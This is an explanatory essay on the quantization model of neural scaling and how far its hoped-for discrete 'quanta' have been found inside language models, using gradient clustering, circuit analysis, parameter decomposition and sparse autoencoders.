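# What the quantization model of neural scaling implies for mechanistic interpretability

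## What does the quantization model claim, and what does it promise for reading networks?

The quantization model of neural scaling is a theory of what neural networks learn as they grow. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network learns many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a bigger network simply has more of them. (The name alludes to Max Planck's quanta of energy and is unrelated to "quantization" in the sense of storing numbers at low precision.) The theory matters to people who study the inside of neural networks because it bears on whether a trained network contains separate units that someone could find and name.

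A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Training improves these predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, but leaves no record of what those numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work this out by reverse engineering the computations inside the trained model.

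A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text or an image. Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a single direction in the space of those numbers. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. "Mechanism" is a looser term for whatever part of the computation produces a given behaviour, and it has no agreed formal definition. Features often can't be read off single neurons. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper attributes such mixtures to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. A sparse autoencoder is meant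 to separate the mixed features by rewriting the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature of the network.

The quantization model came out of a different line of work, on scaling laws. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts, and loss averaged over a large body of text falls as a power law in the number of parameters. Michaud and colleagues measured this on Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. For the six smallest models, the exponent was about 0.083, so each doubling in size cut the loss by roughly 6 percent. The seventh and largest model did not fit this trend.

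Particular abilities can appear abruptly. The best-studied case is the induction head, a circuit of two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text). The first head copies into each position some information about the token before it. The second uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Dursley" has already appeared as the tokens D, urs and ley, then when the model reads another D, the induction head makes urs a more likely prediction. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that these heads form in a narrow window early in training, in models of every size they trained with more than one layer. Most of a model's ability to use earlier context arrives in the same window. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context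 Learning* (2025) describes a small model in which just three of 19 tracked quantities make up the induction head and drive the drop in loss. So a theory of scaling has to explain how the average loss can fall so predictably when at least some of the abilities behind it arrive in jumps.

### Three hypotheses and a power law

Michaud and colleagues answer with three conjectures.

1. Many natural prediction problems break down into a countable set of quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not learned.
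2. Some quanta reduce loss more than others, so well-trained networks learn them in a fixed order, the most useful first, and scaling up means getting further along the sequence.
3. The frequencies with which prediction draws on the quanta follow a power law.

The scaling law follows in a few lines. Call the share of tokens on which a quantum helps prediction its use frequency, and number the quanta from the most used to the least. The power-law conjecture gives quantum k the use frequency

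p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number that sets how fast the frequencies fall. The term ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, and it is there only to make the frequencies add up to one. Now suppose that every token depends on exactly one quantum, and that the average loss on a token is b if the network lacks the quantum and some smaller value a if it has it. A network with the first n quanta then has the mean loss

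L_n = a + (b − a) × T_n

where T_n is the combined use frequency of all the quanta after the nth, the ones still missing. Replacing that sum with an integral from n to infinity gives T_n ≈ n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)), because adding up the tail of a power law lowers its exponent by one. A network with every quantum would reach the loss L_∞ = a. Hence

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

Learning quantum k lowers the mean loss by (b − a) × p_k. A very common quantum produces a visible step in the training curve, like the bump that appears when induction heads form, but the effect of a rare one is too small to see in the average.

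If we also assume that every quantum occupies the same number C of parameters, a network with N parameters holds about N/C quanta, and its excess loss falls as N^−α, with the same exponent as for quanta. A network may also be limited by data. If it needs at least τ examples of a quantum to learn it, the last quantum it can learn from D examples satisfies D × p_n = τ. So n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), more slowly than with parameters. Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with exponents from earlier studies and found them too messy to support or contradict it. When they relaxed the assumptions by letting the loss on an unlearned quantum rise with its rarity, they got the same power law with a logarithmic correction.

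The model's least realistic assumption is that predicting each token depends on a single quantum. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. As models get larger, the loss on a monogenic token should drop once, at the size where the model learns that quantum, while the loss on a polygenic token should improve at several sizes. When they examined individual tokens across the Pythia models, they found some single sharp drops, but improvement at several sizes was much more common. They conclude that most tokens in natural language are polygenic, if the hypothesis is true at all.

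We would expect gradual improvement on a token if the model were learning many small quanta, but equally if learning had no discrete steps. Michaud and colleagues concede that the smooth explanation could be the more parsimonious one, and they call the discreteness of everything models learn "probably our riskiest assumption". The sharp drops don't settle the matter either, because without several training runs at each model size, noise can look like a jump.

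### A task with the quanta built in

Nobody has a list of the quanta of language to check the theory against, so Michaud and colleagues first built a task whose quanta are known. In their "multitask sparse parity" problem, an input has 100 task bits and 500 control bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it indicates which of 500 subtasks applies. Each subtask is to compute the parity of its own set of three task bits, and the network has to learn which three. The parity is 0 if an even number of those bits are 1, and 1 otherwise. Subtask i appears with a frequency proportional to i^−1.4, so α is 0.4.

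They trained small networks with one hidden layer on this, varying the width from 10 to 500 neurons and the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. On any one subtask, the loss stayed flat and then fell abruptly. These drops came at different times for different subtasks, and the mean loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, as a power law. Larger networks and networks trained on more data solved more subtasks, roughly in order of the subtasks' frequency. The exponents fit the theory less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45, because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes.

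The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that language has this structure, because the separate subtasks and the power law were both part of the design. Parity is also an unusually favourable choice because partial knowledge of it doesn't help. Someone who knows two of the three bits can still only guess. Much of language is surely different, since a model that has learned half of physics will predict a physicist's next word better than one that has learned none.

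Later work with similar tasks gives reason to doubt that networks learn quanta in a fixed order. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, confirmed the averaging effect on 64 parity subtasks, where the fall in mean loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median fall on a single subtask. They then made some subtasks build on others. In their account, which quantum a network learns next depends on each quantum's frequency of use divided by its difficulty, and difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. When the composite subtasks were about as common as their components, networks learned the components first. When the composites were five times as common, networks learned most of them first, apparently by a direct shortcut that did not use the components. The training data can therefore determine whether a network builds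 one skill from another or learns the two separately. Michaud and colleagues had already suggested that a graph of dependencies might suit the quanta better than a list.

### The promise for interpretability

Michaud and colleagues write that two properties would make them more optimistic about understanding large models. The first is decomposability, meaning that a model splits into parts, only a few of which matter on any given input. The second is universality, meaning that similar structures recur in models of increasing size. Networks made of quanta would have both properties. If all well-trained networks learn quanta in the same order, a large network has the quanta of a small one plus some rarer ones, so researchers who had catalogued the small network would not need to start again. They conclude that, in that case, "understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta". Researchers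 could then perhaps translate the quanta into something like code, study the code, and eventually run it in place of the network.

A list would also help researchers decide what to study. Michaud (2023), in a talk also titled *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, observed that people in the field tend either to pick a component and ask what it does, or to pick a behaviour and look for its mechanism. He wanted an automatic way to find the right things to explain across everything the model does. The 2023 paper makes a first attempt by clustering tokens by the gradients they produce. He presented this as "an optimistic story", but he was more doubtful in an interview, *Eric Michaud on the Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*: "Who knows whether this is even the right model for thinking about the networks."

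The hope of finding nameable parts in neural networks predates the quantization model. In 2020, Olah and colleagues argued that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across different models. If this last claim, universality, held in its strongest form, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". Their evidence for it was anecdotal, mainly detectors for curves and for contrasts in fine detail that appeared in several image classifiers. They thought circuits research could survive without universality, but would then have to focus on a handful of important models.

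The link to training came from Nanda (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. He had reverse engineered a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, and he noticed that it and several other toy models learned through phase changes, in which performance stalls, improves suddenly and levels off. He tentatively suggested that this happens because the parts of a circuit are useful only in combination. While all the parts are rough, improving any one of them barely lowers the loss, so training changes each one slowly. As they take shape, each makes the others more useful, and learning accelerates. He then speculated that the loss curve of a large model is the sum of many tiny phase changes, and that scaling laws may reflect the statistics of how circuits are distributed. Michaud and colleagues, who acknowledge the influence of this conjecture, added the explicit power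 law and the derivation.

Minniti and colleagues have tried running the quanta in place of a toy network, a three-layer transformer trained to turn numerals into English number names, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". They extracted 13 candidate quanta from the way its predictions improved over training, and built a substitute model around them with 35.7 percent of the original's parameters. The substitute picked the same next word as the original 84.7 percent of the time. Its working parts are still 39 small learned components rather than code. Of these, 23 matched a simple description, such as a certain output word in a certain position, with an F1 score (a joint measure of misses and false alarms) above 0.7. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tried the method on natural language, and they say it remains to be checked whether interventions on the substitute reflect mechanisms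 in the original.

### Two sets of requirements

The derivation of the scaling law assumes that each quantum is learned all at once and that the frequencies with which quanta are used follow a power law. It assumes nothing about how the network implements them, so L_n would be the same even if a skill were spread across every weight and entangled with many others. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) re-derives the law for models that train repeatedly on limited text, and uses it to motivate a joint formula for model size and data, without identifying any quanta.

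A complete list of skills would also not explain how a network performs them. Nanda's network adds using sines and cosines of a few frequencies, out of 56 that would have worked. Networks that use different frequencies have the same skill, but their solutions lie far apart in the space of possible weights. The units may not make sense to people, either. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) say in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* that the quanta researchers recover often do not correspond to interpretable skills, which they consider a practical difficulty.

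Interpretability doesn't depend on either of the derivation's assumptions. It needs parts that a person can understand one at a time, with few of them active on any given input. How the network learned them doesn't matter, since a curve detector that sharpened gradually over training is as easy to understand as one that appeared suddenly. Their frequencies don't matter much either. If a thousand quanta were equally common, loss would fall linearly with the number learned instead of following a power law, but a list of them would be just as useful.

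The 2023 paper by Michaud and colleagues combines the two sets of requirements by defining a quantum as "an indivisible computational module". The scaling law uses only the indivisibility, but the hope of reading networks depends on quanta being modules, parts of the network that someone could isolate and study. Loss curves are poor evidence that such modules exist, especially since rival theories derive the same power laws from smooth learning, so the evidence has to come from studying the models' internals.

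## Have quanta been found inside a language model?

Researchers have found hundreds of groups of tokens that a language model seems to predict in similar ways, but have not shown that any group corresponds to one indivisible part of the model. Michaud and colleagues made the first attempt to find quanta in the 2023 paper itself, where they tried to sort the model's predictions by the skill behind each one.

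### Grouping tokens by their gradients

They call the method Quanta Discovery from Gradients. The gradient for a token is a list with one number per parameter, and each number measures how much the loss on that token would change if the parameter changed slightly. They reasoned that if a model uses the same module to predict two tokens, the two gradients should be similar within that module's parameters and close to zero elsewhere. If it uses different modules, the gradients should hardly overlap.

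They tried this on the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters apart from its embeddings (the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back). From the Pile, Pythia's training text, they took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning that it gave the right token a probability above 90 percent. They chose easy tokens because a model presumably has no mechanism for a prediction it gets wrong, and because they suspected that easy tokens were more often monogenic. They scaled each gradient to the same length and compared every pair by the angle between them. They then sorted the tokens into 400 clusters with spectral clustering, a standard way to group items by pairwise similarity. They chose the number of clusters themselves, so it is not an estimate of how many quanta the model has.

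Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model continues a numbered sequence, and the predicted tokens are different numbers. Another contains predictions of line breaks in text of limited width. But most clusters consisted of predictions of a single token, usually for a coherent reason, and some had no clear theme. When Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering on a model trained on simple children's stories, many clusters were trivial, such as one for predicting "time" after "Once upon a".

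They also left out tokens that the model could predict by induction. These tokens are very common, and the method had trouble clustering them together in early experiments. The exclusion is awkward because induction is the skill with the best independent evidence of a dedicated circuit. If clustering by gradients doesn't group those tokens, it may miss other real mechanisms too.

The cluster sizes offered a test of the power law. If clusters correspond to quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as the use frequencies do, with a slope of −(α+1) on logarithmic axes. The Pythia scaling exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two agree within the error. But the test is very weak, because a slope between −1.04 and −1.44 is consistent with any α from 0.04 to 0.44, which would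 mean that doubling a model's size cuts its excess loss by anything from 3 to 26 percent. When they ran the method on their parity task, where they had set the slope to −1.4, they measured about −1.1.

Even a coherent cluster is only a list of predictions. If two predictions have similar gradients, the same small change to the parameters would improve both. This suggests that the model computes them in the same way, but it doesn't show what the model computes or where. Michaud and colleagues say that the clusters "will not give us a mechanistic understanding of the quanta" and offer them as examples for further study. They also say the method is neither very principled nor scalable.

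### The circuits behind the clusters

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), including Michaud, took up that further study in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used Pythia-70M, which is the same small model, named by a parameter count that includes embeddings. The nodes in their circuits are sparse autoencoder latents, plus error terms for whatever the autoencoders fail to capture. For each latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's loss on the correct token, and kept the latents with a large effect. They then did the same for the connections between latents. On subject-verb agreement, a standard test case, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

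They then clustered tokens with several variants of the 2023 method, using activations, gradients or both, and automatically computed circuits for thousands of clusters. They examined two clusters closely. Each had looked like a single mechanism, but its circuit combined several.

Cluster 382 is about continuing numbered sequences. Its circuit contains general succession latents, which promote the next item after many different numbers and letters, and narrow induction latents, which each respond to only one repeated pattern. If a text has the headings "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3", followed by another "Chapter", a narrow induction latent picks up the 3 that followed the word last time, and a succession latent turns it into a 4.

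In cluster 475, the model predicts the word "to" before a verb through two pathways. One set of latents responds to words that an infinitive can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". The other responds to the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". Both pathways affect the output in the last layer without fully merging.

These cases seem to go wrong for different reasons. Cluster 475 apparently lumps together two kinds of sentence that happen to have the same answer, and a finer clustering might separate them. In cluster 382, two mechanisms work together on the same token, and no clustering could separate them because each token can belong to only one cluster. Michaud and colleagues call such a token polygenic, and they had warned that their clustering method unrealistically assumed every token is monogenic.

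This is compatible with the quantization hypothesis, since succession and induction could each be a quantum, but it makes it harder to say how big a quantum is. If the model has a separate induction latent for the number 3, we can't tell from the circuits whether to count one quantum for induction or one for every number, partly because the latents themselves may not be the right units. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that much of their evaluation is qualitative, and most of the thousands of circuits have no human labels.

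### Clusters from susceptibilities

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, clustered far more tokens with a different measure of similarity. They sample many slightly altered versions of a trained model's weights, favouring those that keep its loss low. Across these versions they track the loss on one token and a measurement at one attention head. The susceptibility of head C to token y in context x is

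χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

where w stands for the weights, φ_C is the measurement at the head, ℓ_xy is the loss on the token and L is the mean loss over all text. It estimates how the head would respond if that token became slightly more common after that context in the training data. Calculating it for every head gives each token a profile, and tokens that the model predicts in similar ways should have similar profiles.

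They computed profiles for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, an even smaller model than the one used in 2023, and linked each token to those with the most similar profiles. They then searched for groups of tokens with many links inside the group and few to tokens outside it, removing each group before looking for the next. This method doesn't require choosing the number of clusters beforehand, but it still depends on settings such as how isolated a group must be.

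The search produced 510 clusters. In a random sample of 30, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 percent of their tokens. Several clusters reflect more than which token is predicted. For example, asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for formatting fall into different clusters, while the letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they appear as variables after a multiplication sign.

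Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with SAE latents to see whether another method finds the same structure. They counted a match when a latent was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on those of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 percent) had a match. They warn against reading too much into this figure, because several latents are normally active on any one token, while their method puts a token in at most one cluster. A token with several explanations may therefore land in a cluster that reflects only one of them. The latents also came from Pythia-70M, because none were available for the smaller model. The overlap is reassuring about both methods, but it does not establish a one-to-one correspondence between clusters and latents.

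The results for larger models are mixed. When Gordon and colleagues recomputed the profiles in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens from the same Pythia-14M cluster still tended to lie close together, while randomly chosen tokens did not. We would expect this if large models keep the quanta of small ones. But when they searched for clusters in the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358, although under the quantization model larger networks should have more quanta. Gordon and colleagues suggest that susceptibilities are harder to estimate in large models, and that a model which responds to more patterns may have blurrier clusters. Either could be true, but for now we can't use the number of clusters to count quanta.

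They explain the clusters by "modes", which they describe as very similar to quanta. The modes come from a table with a row for every context and a column for every possible next token, where each cell holds the probability of that token in that context. A singular value decomposition rewrites the table as a weighted sum of simple patterns, which are the modes. In a toy example where a capitalised word or a new line may follow a sentence, one mode captures the average of the two and another the contrast between them. Every real token involves a mixture of modes. A cluster forms when many tokens share a dominant mode and the model responds strongly to it.

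Modes resemble quanta, but a mode belongs to the data, while Michaud and colleagues defined a quantum as a module of the network. Two models trained on the same text are exposed to the same modes, even if they process them with different machinery. So the fact that clusters persist across model sizes is good evidence that the models respond to the same regularities, but weaker evidence that they contain the same parts. Modes also need not be all or nothing, since a model's response to one can grow gradually during training.

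### Skills that depend on each other and share neurons

Trying to remove a skill is a more direct test of whether it is a separate part of the network. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried this in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using an extension of the parity task in which several control bits can be on at once. When they are, the network has to compute the parity of all the corresponding task bits together.

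In the first experiment, four simple subtasks used four bits each, and a composite subtask used all 16. Of 40 networks trained on the simple subtasks and the composite together, 27 learned the composite, most of them within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite alone had learned it after 2 billion examples. The networks trained on both probably learn the four small parities first and then combine the results, so they never have to discover a 16-bit parity from scratch. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers learned the composite faster and more often than networks with one, of which 19 out of 40 succeeded.

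As in the experiments of Minniti and colleagues, frequency alone did not determine what the networks learned. Every batch held the same number of composite examples, whether or not it included the parts. The paper acknowledges that the task is contrived and that the strength of such effects in real data is unknown. Dependence between skills need not be a problem for interpretability, as long as the simple skills remain identifiable inside the complex one, but researchers would need to know how the quanta connect as well as what they are.

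The second experiment casts more doubt on the idea of removable units. The researchers trained networks on two composite skills that had no task bits in common, and on the three simple parts of each. They then tried to keep one composite skill and delete the other by pruning the neurons that mattered least to the first. After pruning, they briefly trained the network on the first skill to repair the damage. Often, when they had pruned as much as they could without losing the first skill, they could still recover some of the second. The two skills shared neurons despite being unrelated. How much they shared varied with the random starting weights, so pruning could separate the skills cleanly in some networks but not in others that had the same skills.

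Michaud and colleagues made the skills separable by training the network further on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. They could then prune more neurons, and the unwanted skill did not come back. This is useful for building specialised models, but the method changes the network, so it doesn't show that the original had separate parts.

They saw something similar when they tried to prune Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, down to a model of Python code. Removing components at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, after they trained the pruned model for a while. They found no set of "Python neurons". Their pruning method was simple, as they point out, and a better one might do more.

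The skills may still be separate. If networks store features in superposition, each feature is spread over many neurons, so deleting neurons is the wrong way to remove a skill. But the paper also suggests that a model's abilities may instead come from "a single unified algorithm" rather than the large collection of task-specific circuits that the quantization model assumes, in which case there would be much less to separate.

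### Dividing up the parameters

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that look for mechanisms in the weights without assuming that they line up with neurons. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) motivates this approach by arguing that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first of these methods, which treats all of a network's parameters as one long vector and splits it into a sum of component vectors, chosen so that only a few are needed on any one input. Two components can use the same neuron or even the same weight. Several can also be active on one token, so the method doesn't need to assume that tokens are monogenic.

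The original version took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method more practical by building the components from simpler pieces and learning to predict which pieces matter on each input. In toy models with known mechanisms, the new version recovered those mechanisms more accurately than the original.

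In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to a complete, though small, language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile. They decomposed it into subcomponents, each a very simple (rank-one) part of a single weight matrix. The subcomponents must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be necessary on any input. It must also be possible to remove the unnecessary ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, without disturbing the output. To enforce this, the training procedure searches for the combination of removals that disturbs the output most, which makes it hard for a subcomponent that affects the output to be classed as unnecessary.

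Many of the resulting subcomponents have recognisable roles. One is active on certain forms of verbs like "is", and together with another it detects "it" followed by such a verb. Subcomponents in the attention layers typically span several heads, which would explain why studying one head at a time can be confusing. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how subcomponents interact when the model closes a bracket or chooses a gendered pronoun. They also changed the model's predictions about emotions in a predictable way by editing its weights by hand.

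This is probably the closest anyone has come to finding the kind of modules the quantization model needs, but the subcomponents are not quanta. A skill such as closing brackets involves a network of subcomponents, so each one is closer to part of a skill than to a whole skill. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping subcomponents into larger components, but they rarely used it because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. The method could succeed even if the quantization model's account of scaling were wrong.

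The method also assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. A network without such structure would be hard to reconstruct from a few pieces at a time, so the assumption has empirical content. Bushnaq and colleagues describe components that meet all their criteria as strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

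### From networks to code

Michaud and colleagues hoped in 2023 that researchers could eventually translate quanta into something like code. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues tried the translation step on small recurrent networks, each of which had learned one simple task on lists of numbers, such as adding two binary numbers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next.

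Their program searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly and then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. Next, it looks for discrete values in the hidden states. In the network for binary addition, the states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carried bit. After identifying what the states represent, the program can write the network's operation as a lookup table, search for the shortest formula that reproduces the table, and put the formula into a Python program.

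This worked for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote correct programs from examples for 30 of the 62, but it failed on 13 of the 32 that the new method solved. The method failed on almost half the tasks even though the selection was favourable. The researchers had discarded any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, and all the remaining tasks involved whole numbers or bits. Each network also had only one task to perform, so the method never had to separate one skill from another, which has proved so difficult in language models.

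## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders the quanta?

The latents of sparse autoencoders probably don't correspond one-to-one with quanta. They resemble quanta in that common ones are easier to find than rare ones, but which latents a researcher gets depends on the dictionary size and the random initialization. The comparison is still useful because sparse autoencoders address the difficulty Michaud and colleagues ran into when they pruned networks, which is that separate skills may share neurons.

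### A small network that simulates a larger one

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used very small networks to show how features can share space. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature, and most of them can be zero. The network has to squeeze the list x into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the network's direction for one feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

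When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it represents depends on how often the features are active. If they are always active, it represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension. It represents more of them when they are rarely active. When five equally important features are each active 5 percent of the time, their directions form a regular pentagon.

Because the directions overlap, one active feature makes some of the others look slightly active, which is called interference. A negative offset followed by ReLU can remove small false signals, so interference causes errors mainly when several features are active together, which is rare if the features are sparse. If two independent features are each active on one input in a thousand, both are active on one input in a million. The network does slightly worse on those few inputs, but it can represent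 a feature that it would otherwise have to leave out.

A network can also compute with features that share dimensions. Without superposition, the toy network needs two neurons to calculate the absolute value of one feature. Elhage and colleagues gave it 100 features and 40 neurons, and when the features were sparse enough, it handled more features than it had neurons. They hypothesised that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In this hypothetical larger network, called the disentangled model, each feature has its own neuron and features don't interfere with each other.

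If Elhage and colleagues are right, a list of a network's features is a list of the neurons in its disentangled model. They wanted such a list for much the same reason that Michaud and colleagues wanted a list of quanta. With a complete list, researchers could make claims about everything a network does, including claims that it lacks certain circuits.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the disentangled model's activations from the real ones. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to one of Anthropic's commercial models takes a vector of activations x and calculates a strength f_i(x), zero or above, for each latent i. It then multiplies each latent's direction d_i by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get an approximation x̂. Training minimises the average of

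L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths of all the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Weighting each strength by ‖d_i‖, the length of its direction, prevents the autoencoder from shrinking the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long. Some newer autoencoders, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

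Neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder's loss depends on what the network does with the activations afterwards. Training favors describing each activation vector with few features, whether or not those features match the network's own parts.

### Chemical elements in order of frequency

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for latents that represented particular chemical elements. Elements that appear often in the training text almost always had one, while rarer elements did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the pattern was similar for cities, animals and foods.

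A dictionary consistently became more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the number of working latents, meaning those that became active in testing. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million working latents, so its threshold was slightly under one mention per 12 million tokens.

This looks a lot like the quantization model, with separate units that arrive in order of frequency. There is a second resemblance in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where features in the toy networks jumped from one geometric arrangement to another during training, and the loss dropped as they did. Elhage and colleagues suspected, as Nanda did, that the loss curves of large models contain many such jumps even though they look smooth.

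But all three dictionaries describe the same finished model. Larger dictionaries picked up the elements in a particular order, but Claude could have learned them in a different one. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two orders, because they trained the dictionaries on text very similar to Claude's training text. A dictionary can also lack latents for things the model knows. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of them. The jumps in the toy networks are weak evidence as well, since a feature can change its arrangement without the network learning anything new. Elhage and colleagues were also much less sure that their results on training would carry over to real models.

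Features and quanta are also different kinds of thing. A feature is something a network represents, a circuit is something it computes, and a quantum is something it has learned. For induction, the quantum would be the skill and the circuit would be the pair of attention heads, but no single feature is the skill. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that is active when a function in a program adds two numbers. When they forced it to a high value while Claude processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude gave the answer 3. The latent affects which operation the model carries out but does not do the addition. Likewise, we can't tell from a latent for a rare element how many facts Claude has learned about that element, and each fact could be a separate quantum.

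In the derivation of the scaling law, each token also depends on only one quantum, whereas the dictionaries used an average of up to about 300 latents per token. To equate quanta with features, we would need a reason to think that learning one skill creates exactly one feature, and neither theory gives one.

### Dictionaries that disagree

The smallest of three sparse autoencoder dictionaries had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. If latents were quanta, the number of San Francisco quanta in the same model would depend on the size of the dictionary.

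Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this more systematically. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides further). Working mainly with GPT-2 Small, they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768.

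This result alone would fit the quantization model, since a larger dictionary should find more units. But other latents from the larger dictionary made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller dictionary already contained the same information. Some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, which the larger dictionary had apparently merged.

The penalty in the loss explains why. Suppose that a network represents "blue" and "square" by perpendicular directions of length one, and that an image of a blue square activates both with strength one. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the vector equally well with a penalty of √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. For three colours and three shapes, the penalty therefore favours nine latents for the combinations over six for the individual colours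 and shapes, if the dictionary is large enough. Enlarging a dictionary can thus improve its reconstruction of the activations while moving its latents further from the simplest units.

To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The latents are evidently not atomic, but the second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variation in their directions. The rest may include something specific to Einstein, such as what he discovered.

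Absorption is a further problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give an example from Chanin and colleagues in which one latent represents words that start with L and another represents the word "lion". The general latent may not activate on "lion", because the specific one can also encode the first letter and sparse autoencoders are trained to use few latents. A latent that seems to have a simple meaning then has arbitrary exceptions. It also activates less often than it should for that meaning, so counting activations is a poor way to test whether the quanta's use frequencies follow a power law.

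Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries trained identically except for the random starting point. They matched each latent in one dictionary with its best counterpart in another and counted the pair as shared if their directions were similar enough. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared only 30 percent. For Pythia-160M, the figure was 42 percent; even across nine dictionaries, about 35 percent of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared latents made sense to human readers. Larger dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they were converging on one true list.

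Dictionaries trained with the penalty in the formula above had more latents in common than TopK dictionaries did, and earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90 percent of latents were shared. The most frequently active latents tended to appear in every dictionary, and the rarest in only one. The method is therefore least reliable for rare units, which are the ones that distinguish a large network from a small one if the quantization model is right.

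*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers the best defense of sparse autoencoders. It trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that a latent in one dictionary reappeared, on average, in about 75 percent of the others. Most latents recurred in either nearly all of the other dictionaries or almost none.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some of the stable latents from the reconstruction hurt the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio to compensate for the unstable latents being active less often. Descriptions of the unstable latents more often mentioned fragments of words, while the stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meaning.

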